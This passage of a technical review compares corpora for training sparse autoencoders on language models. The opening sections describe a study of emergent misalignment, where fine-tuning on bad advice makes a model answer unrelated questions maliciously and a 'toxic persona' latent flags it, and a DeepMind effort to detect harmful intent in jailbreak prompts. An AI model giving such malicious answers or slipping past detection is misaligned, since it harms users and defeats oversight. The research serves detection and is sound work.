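The strongest case for pretraining text comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as incorrect car maintenance advice, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens from the model's pretraining distribution. The autoencoder has 2.1 million latents, with 64 active at a time. They chose pretraining text because they hypothesised that the representations behind this kind of generalisation form during pretraining.

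They then applied the autoencoder to conversations with post-trained versions of GPT-4o, before and after the bad fine-tuning. For each latent, they measured how much its average activation rose on 44 test questions. They took the thousand latents with the largest increases and narrowed them to ten by checking which ones could change the model's behaviour.

One of the ten, which they call the toxic persona latent, separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activation also gave early warning, rising when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

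So an autoencoder trained on no dedicated chat data can produce very useful readings of chat. What activates the latent in web text helps explain why. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, and several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or fiction. Novels, memoirs and forums are full of such material, so pretraining text contains many examples of the concept that mattered in the conversations.

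The study has no chat-trained autoencoder for comparison, and its method can find only concepts that have a latent. If the fine-tuning also changed something specific to conversations for which the autoencoder had no latent, the ranking would not include it. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward, since they already knew about the bad behaviour and the fine-tuning was brief. They expect that longer fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn a joint dictionary for two models.

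### Google DeepMind's attempt to close the gap

If web text were the whole problem, training the autoencoders on chat should solve it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They compared autoencoder latents with a linear classifier trained directly on the hidden states.

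The linear classifier was almost perfect, with an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) above 0.999 even on new data sets with new jailbreaks. The best single latent did much worse. DeepMind had trained its public autoencoders for the chat model on pretraining text formatted as user messages, as in the Qwen study, and the team suspected that this was why. They trained new autoencoders on chat data and, separately, continued training the existing ones on it. Both methods helped by similar amounts, but they closed only about half of the gap to the linear classifier.

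Combinations of five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts, but generalised less well to new kinds than the linear classifier did. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that a few clean concepts would generalise better than a classifier that could use every coordinate.

They also measured how much information the autoencoders lose overall, by training a linear classifier on the reconstructed states instead of the real ones. On the new kinds of prompts, this lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and by 0.039 with the chat-trained one. Training on chat text therefore recovered less than a fifth of the loss from reconstruction, though it closed half the gap for single latents. It seems to have helped mostly by gathering the concept into one latent, and much less by preserving information that the original autoencoder had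 lost.

The team added the harmful prompts from their own classifier training to the chat text, at several levels of repetition, and saw no significant improvement. This should have helped if rarity were the only obstacle, though they warn that their measurements are noisy, and the extra training was short. Harmful intent may also not be a simple concept in the model, in which case no corpus would produce a clean latent for it. They consider both this and incomplete dictionaries as possible causes, and suspect a mixture.

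They advise practitioners to train an autoencoder on pretraining data and then continue training it on a small amount of chat. This takes less compute than training a new one from scratch, and in their tests it performed no worse.

How researchers feed text to the model may also matter. Autoencoder training usually cuts joined documents into equal blocks, as the tuned lens recipe does, so a conversation can begin mid-block, after unrelated text that affects its hidden states. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared blocks of Pile text, blocks of fine-tuning conversations, and the same conversations processed one at a time, using 41 million tokens for each. On Llama 3.2 3B, 7.0 percent of latents were high-quality with Pile blocks, 10.2 percent with conversation blocks, and 21.1 percent with separate conversations. Keeping conversations whole made a bigger difference than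 replacing web text with conversations. All three autoencoders may have been far from fully trained, since each used only a tenth as many tokens as the Qwen study.

### Dictionary size, token budget or concept

The studies that favour pretraining text used larger autoencoders, trained them for longer and looked for different things.

| Work | Web-trained autoencoder's latents | Training tokens | Target on chat text |
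|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | 32,768 | 400 million | Refusal direction |
| Galichin and colleagues | 65,536 | 2 billion | Average variance, refusal direction |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million | 136 billion | Latents that rise after bad fine-tuning |

The total number of tokens is the least convincing explanation. In the Qwen study, training on 100 million tokens of instructions worked better than training on 400 million tokens of the Pile, and in *Feature Drift*, 0.5 billion tokens of chat worked better than 2 billion of SlimPajama. The number of examples of the concept in those tokens is probably what matters. At the invented frequencies above, 100 million tokens of chat would include 100,000 harmful requests, and 400 million tokens of web text would include 400. OpenAI's 136 billion tokens would include 136,000, so a very large budget could make up for a poor corpus if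 the dictionary were also large enough.

Dictionary size is harder to rule out. OpenAI's autoencoder has 64 times as many latents as the ones for Qwen. In a rough model where a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank and training gives latents to the most frequent concepts first, a dictionary 64 times larger would cover concepts up to 64 times rarer. That would be enough for a concept 50 times rarer in web text than in chat, but not for one a thousand times rarer. Galichin and colleagues doubled the dictionary and still got a poor reconstruction of refusal, though in a different model and with a stricter fit.

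The choice of concept is the explanation that best fits the results. Villains and sarcasm are common in books and on the web, while the end of a harmful request to an assistant is not. DeepMind's project involved another common concept, question marks, for which any corpus would produce a latent. While checking their data, the team noticed that this latent was one of the best at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which led them to discover that only the harmless set contained questions.

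None of these studies varied both dictionary size and corpus for a single concept. Kissane and colleagues suggested starting with the autoencoders DeepMind has already released for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents and were all trained on pretraining text. Repeating the refusal measurement at each size would show whether a large enough web-trained dictionary has a good latent for refusal. Training chat autoencoders at two or three of the same sizes would then show how many extra latents it takes to make up for training on web text.

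## Sparse autoencoders trained on the model's own text or on a selected sample

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on text sampled from the model under study or on only part of an existing corpus. Sampling from the model avoids having to know or infer its pretraining mixture. Using part of a corpus requires deciding how much text to keep and how to select it.

### Text sampled from the model

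*FaithfulSAE* trains sparse autoencoders on text generated by the model being studied. Each model generated roughly 100 million tokens, or 180 million for Llama 3.1 8B, from prompts containing only the marker that opens a document. This text stands in for the model's training data, which its developers may not disclose. The paper hypothesizes that text unfamiliar to the model gives an autoencoder "fake features", which misrepresent the model's internal states.

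To count fake latents, the researchers run random sequences of tokens through the model. They count a latent as fake if it is active on more than 10 percent of this input. To measure stability, they train two autoencoders that differ only in the random seed and pair up their latents one to one. They count a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between its two directions is at least 0.7.

The table gives the percentage of shared latents and the average number of fake latents. The paper reports fake latents as percentages, which are converted here to counts using the size of each dictionary.

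| Model | Shared: own text | Shared: Pile | Shared: FineWeb | Fake: own text | Fake: Pile | Fake: FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% | 14.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% | 100.0 | 104.5 | 110.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 35.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 68.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
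| Pythia 1.4B | 71.5% | Not reported | Not reported | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.1% | Not reported | Not reported | 71.5 | 68.5 | 67.0 |

Autoencoders trained on the Pile were more stable than those trained on the model's own text in all five comparisons, and those trained on FineWeb were more stable in four. (According to the paper's text, both datasets did better for every model, but its figures show that FineWeb did not for GPT-2.) Training on the model's own text produced the fewest fake latents for every model except the two Pythias. But the autoencoders have between 12,288 and 18,432 latents, so even the largest gap, 22 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, is only about 0.1 percent of the dictionary.

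The Pythia result is easy to explain because EleutherAI trained those models on the Pile. The GPT-2 result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that unfamiliar text causes fake latents. GPT-2's training data, WebText, consisted of web pages, as FineWeb does, and had little of the code and technical text that is common in the Pile. The Pile should therefore have produced more fake latents than FineWeb, but it produced fewer.

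The measure may also count useful latents as fake. A latent that responds to a tenth of all random tokens is probably dense, meaning that it responds to much ordinary text too. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that some dense latents track a token's position or part of speech. Random tokens still have positions, so a position latent should be active on them. When Sun and Stolfo removed the directions that dense latents occupy and trained new autoencoders, few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that dense latents reflect something in the hidden states. Consistent with this, the number of fake latents in the table varies much more between models than between corpora for the same model.

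The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the reconstructed hidden states for two sentiment tasks and one task about whether a sentence is grammatical, giving 18 comparisons across six models. The autoencoder trained on the model's own text had the highest accuracy in 12 of them, including all six on grammar, though one of those wins was 68.89 percent against 68.88. The choice of training text hardly mattered for these tasks, with average accuracy across all 18 comparisons at 81.0 percent for the model's own text, 80.9 for FineWeb and 80.8 for the Pile.

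Instruction data made more difference. Pythia's base models had no instruction tuning, so the researchers used three instruction data sets as unfamiliar text. For Pythia 2.8B, the autoencoders shared 29.1 percent of their latents when trained on the model's own text, and 22.3, 22.1 and 12.8 percent when trained on the instruction sets. For Pythia 1.4B, the results for two of the three sets were within 0.2 points of the result for the model's own text. Instruction sets are also narrower than general text, so we can't tell from these results whether the problem was unfamiliarity or lack of variety.

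I find another of their experiments more persuasive, in which they trained each Pythia model's autoencoders on text generated by the other model. Sharing fell from 29.1 to 22.9 percent for the larger model and from 71.5 to 68.9 percent for the smaller one. Both models were trained on the Pile, so their samples should cover much the same subjects. Using text from the exact model being studied may therefore have some benefit, although each of these figures comes from a single pair of seeds.

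### What the samples leave out

Some evidence supports treating a model's samples as a stand-in for its pretraining text. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) found that text the SmolLM models generated from an empty or neutral prompt was closer to the pretraining corpus than their continuations of 1,000-token passages were. This shows that a typical sample resembles something in the corpus, but a set of such samples could still miss large parts of it.

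Rare text is the most likely to be missing from a corpus sampled from a language model. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that models give too little probability to well-formed sequences, especially rare ones, and too much to rare ill-formed sequences. A sampled corpus would therefore contain too little unusual but correct text and too much garbled text.

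Decoding settings can make this worse. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, most systems adjust the model's probabilities with a setting called temperature before they pick a token. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 99 and 1 percent to two possible next tokens. Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the rare token's probability to 0.14 percent, and because the model samples this way at every token, unusual documents become much rarer still. A temperature of 1.3 raises the rare token's probability to 2.8 percent, but it also makes the model more likely to choose unlikely tokens that are mistakes.

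*FaithfulSAE* does not state the temperature used to generate its texts. It compares their first tokens with the model's own predictions for that position, and for Gemma 2 2B the KL divergence is 2.24. The texts begin with only about 1,000 different tokens, although there are about 118,000 texts if they average 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. Sampling that many first tokens from the model's unaltered predictions should give a divergence far below 1, so something other than chance probably altered the distribution. To get more variety, the researchers suggest a higher temperature or choosing the first token uniformly from the vocabulary.

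The researchers did not test any chat models, which add a further difficulty because the text they generate from open-ended prompts tends to concentrate on a few topics. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) sampled 50 replies to each of eight vague prompts at a temperature of 1, from a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model's topics were much more concentrated in every domain. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used minimal, topic-neutral prompts and found strong preferences in each model family. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, produced programming content 27.1 percent of the time and mathematics 24.6 percent. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions. Much of the output also degenerated into repeated phrases, which would add tokens to the autoencoder's training text without adding much variety. An autoencoder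 trained on this output would learn a lot about code but little about most of what people ask a chat model.

The losses can build up over repeated rounds of sampling and training. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own samples for five rounds and compared them with copies trained on fresh parts of the Pile. Perplexity on real text ended up 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia 160M and 1.46 times for Gemma 2 2B. With unlimited samples at a temperature of 1, a model would have nothing to learn from its own text, because it already predicts that text as well as possible. *FaithfulSAE* avoids the accumulation because it samples only once and leaves the model unchanged, but a single round of samples can still reflect the model's distribution imperfectly.

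Gupte and colleagues also adapted an existing autoencoder to each new version of the model. This largely restored reconstruction, but again did not guarantee useful latents. In Pythia, classifiers that used only the few most relevant latents still did worse than in the control, even where classifiers using all the latents had recovered.

### How much of a corpus to keep

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* measures how much of a known corpus, FineWeb, an autoencoder needs. The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B with four autoencoder designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most activations at zero. They ran text through each model, collected the hidden states in batches, and kept 1, 5, 10 or 100 percent of each batch, which left 5, 25, 50 or 500 million states for training.

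The small budgets save work on training the autoencoder but little on running the model, which still has to process the full stream of text. The chosen states also come from many more documents than a corpus of 5 million tokens would contain, so training on a corpus that small probably wouldn't give equally good results.

The autoencoders needed few training states to reconstruct the model's states well. The reconstruction score is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when reconstructions replace the real states, where 1 is perfect and 0 is as bad as setting the states to zero. For one Gemma BatchTopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents and about 80 active per token, the score was 0.979 with 5 million training states, 0.985 with 50 million and 0.987 with 500 million.

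The latents took much longer to settle. The next table shows the percentage that match a latent in the 500-million-state autoencoder. A match requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

| Model and design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
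| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

A looser test gives a much more favorable result. For 67 percent of the latents in Gemma's BatchTopK autoencoder with 5 million states, matching by either direction gives the same partner in the larger autoencoder. But partners can respond to very different text. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematics and code.

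The strict percentages are also hard to interpret. There is no second run with 500 million states to compare against, so the highest percentage that could be expected is unknown. If two full runs shared only 40 percent of their latents, 29 percent would be a good result. However, in two of the three published examples, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, independent runs would probably agree less.

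The paper is also unclear about how long the smaller autoencoders trained. It describes using each chosen state once and keeping the number of training steps the same for every budget. At 2,048 states per step, 5 million states last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If the small runs were shorter, some of the missing matches reflect too little training rather than too little data.

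Either way, the autoencoders behind the stability figures for generated text were trained on 100 to 150 million tokens, and latents in this study were still changing quickly at 50 million. The low sharing in the Llama 8B autoencoders may be partly due to training on too few tokens.

### Random and diverse samples

The researchers compared random sampling, which ignores what a state looks like, with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the state farthest from those already chosen so that the selection spreads out. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent from examples, then tested how well the description predicted the latent's activity on new text. The results below are for the same Gemma autoencoder.

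| States | Selection | Reconstruction | Interpretability | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Random | 0.979 | 0.815 | 80 |
| 5 million | Farthest-point | 0.951 | 0.819 | 51 |
| 25 million | Random | 0.985 | 0.833 | 81 |
| 25 million | Farthest-point | 0.974 | 0.845 | 55 |
| 50 million | Random | 0.985 | 0.835 | 80 |
| 50 million | Farthest-point | 0.979 | 0.853 | 58 |
| 500 million | All | 0.987 | 0.821 | 80 |

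Random sampling did better on reconstruction at every budget. Farthest-point sampling did better on interpretability here and in 79 percent of all matched comparisons.

The last column complicates this, because autoencoders with fewer active latents usually get higher interpretability scores. In a second set of Gemma BatchTopK autoencoders, farthest-point sampling with 50 million states scored 0.811 with 116 active latents. Random sampling scored 0.835 with 80 active latents and 0.778 with 160, and interpolating linearly between those two scores gives about 0.81 at 116. So sparsity could explain nearly all of the gain for this design. It can't explain as much of the gain for the Matryoshka design with 65,536 latents, where farthest-point sampling scored 0.856 with 117 active latents, higher than random sampling's 0.829 with 80 and 0.823 with 160.

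A small example shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose a stream has 1,000 states, of which 990 lie close together and 10 are scattered far away, and a researcher keeps 100. A random sample has about 99 common states and one rare one, in proportion to the stream. A farthest-point sample may include all 10 rare states, which raises their share from 1 to 10 percent. Rare patterns then count ten times as much in the autoencoder's loss, so they are more likely to get latents, which leaves fewer for common patterns.

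Reweighting can undo the distortion. If $p$ is the distribution of states in the stream, $q$ is their distribution in the sample and $\ell$ is the loss on one state, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell(h)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(h)}{q(h)}\,\ell(h)\right]$$

as long as $q$ includes every state that $p$ does. In the example, each rare state would get a weight of 0.1 and each common one a weight of 1.1. The loss is then the average over the original stream again, but a latent for the rare pattern is also worth no more than it was there. The researcher has to decide which states should count, and no sampling method can make that decision.

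A hidden state that is far from the others does not necessarily represent a rare meaning. With a budget of 5 million, the state vectors chosen by farthest-point sampling were on average 29 percent longer than those in the stream for Gemma and 34 percent longer for Qwen, while random samples matched the stream. Long vectors are far from most others, whether or not they represent an unusual concept. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026), which is about choosing training images, instead uses a trained sparse autoencoder to score common and rare factors separately. A similar method could select text for a new autoencoder, but it would overlook any concept for which the first autoencoder had no latent.
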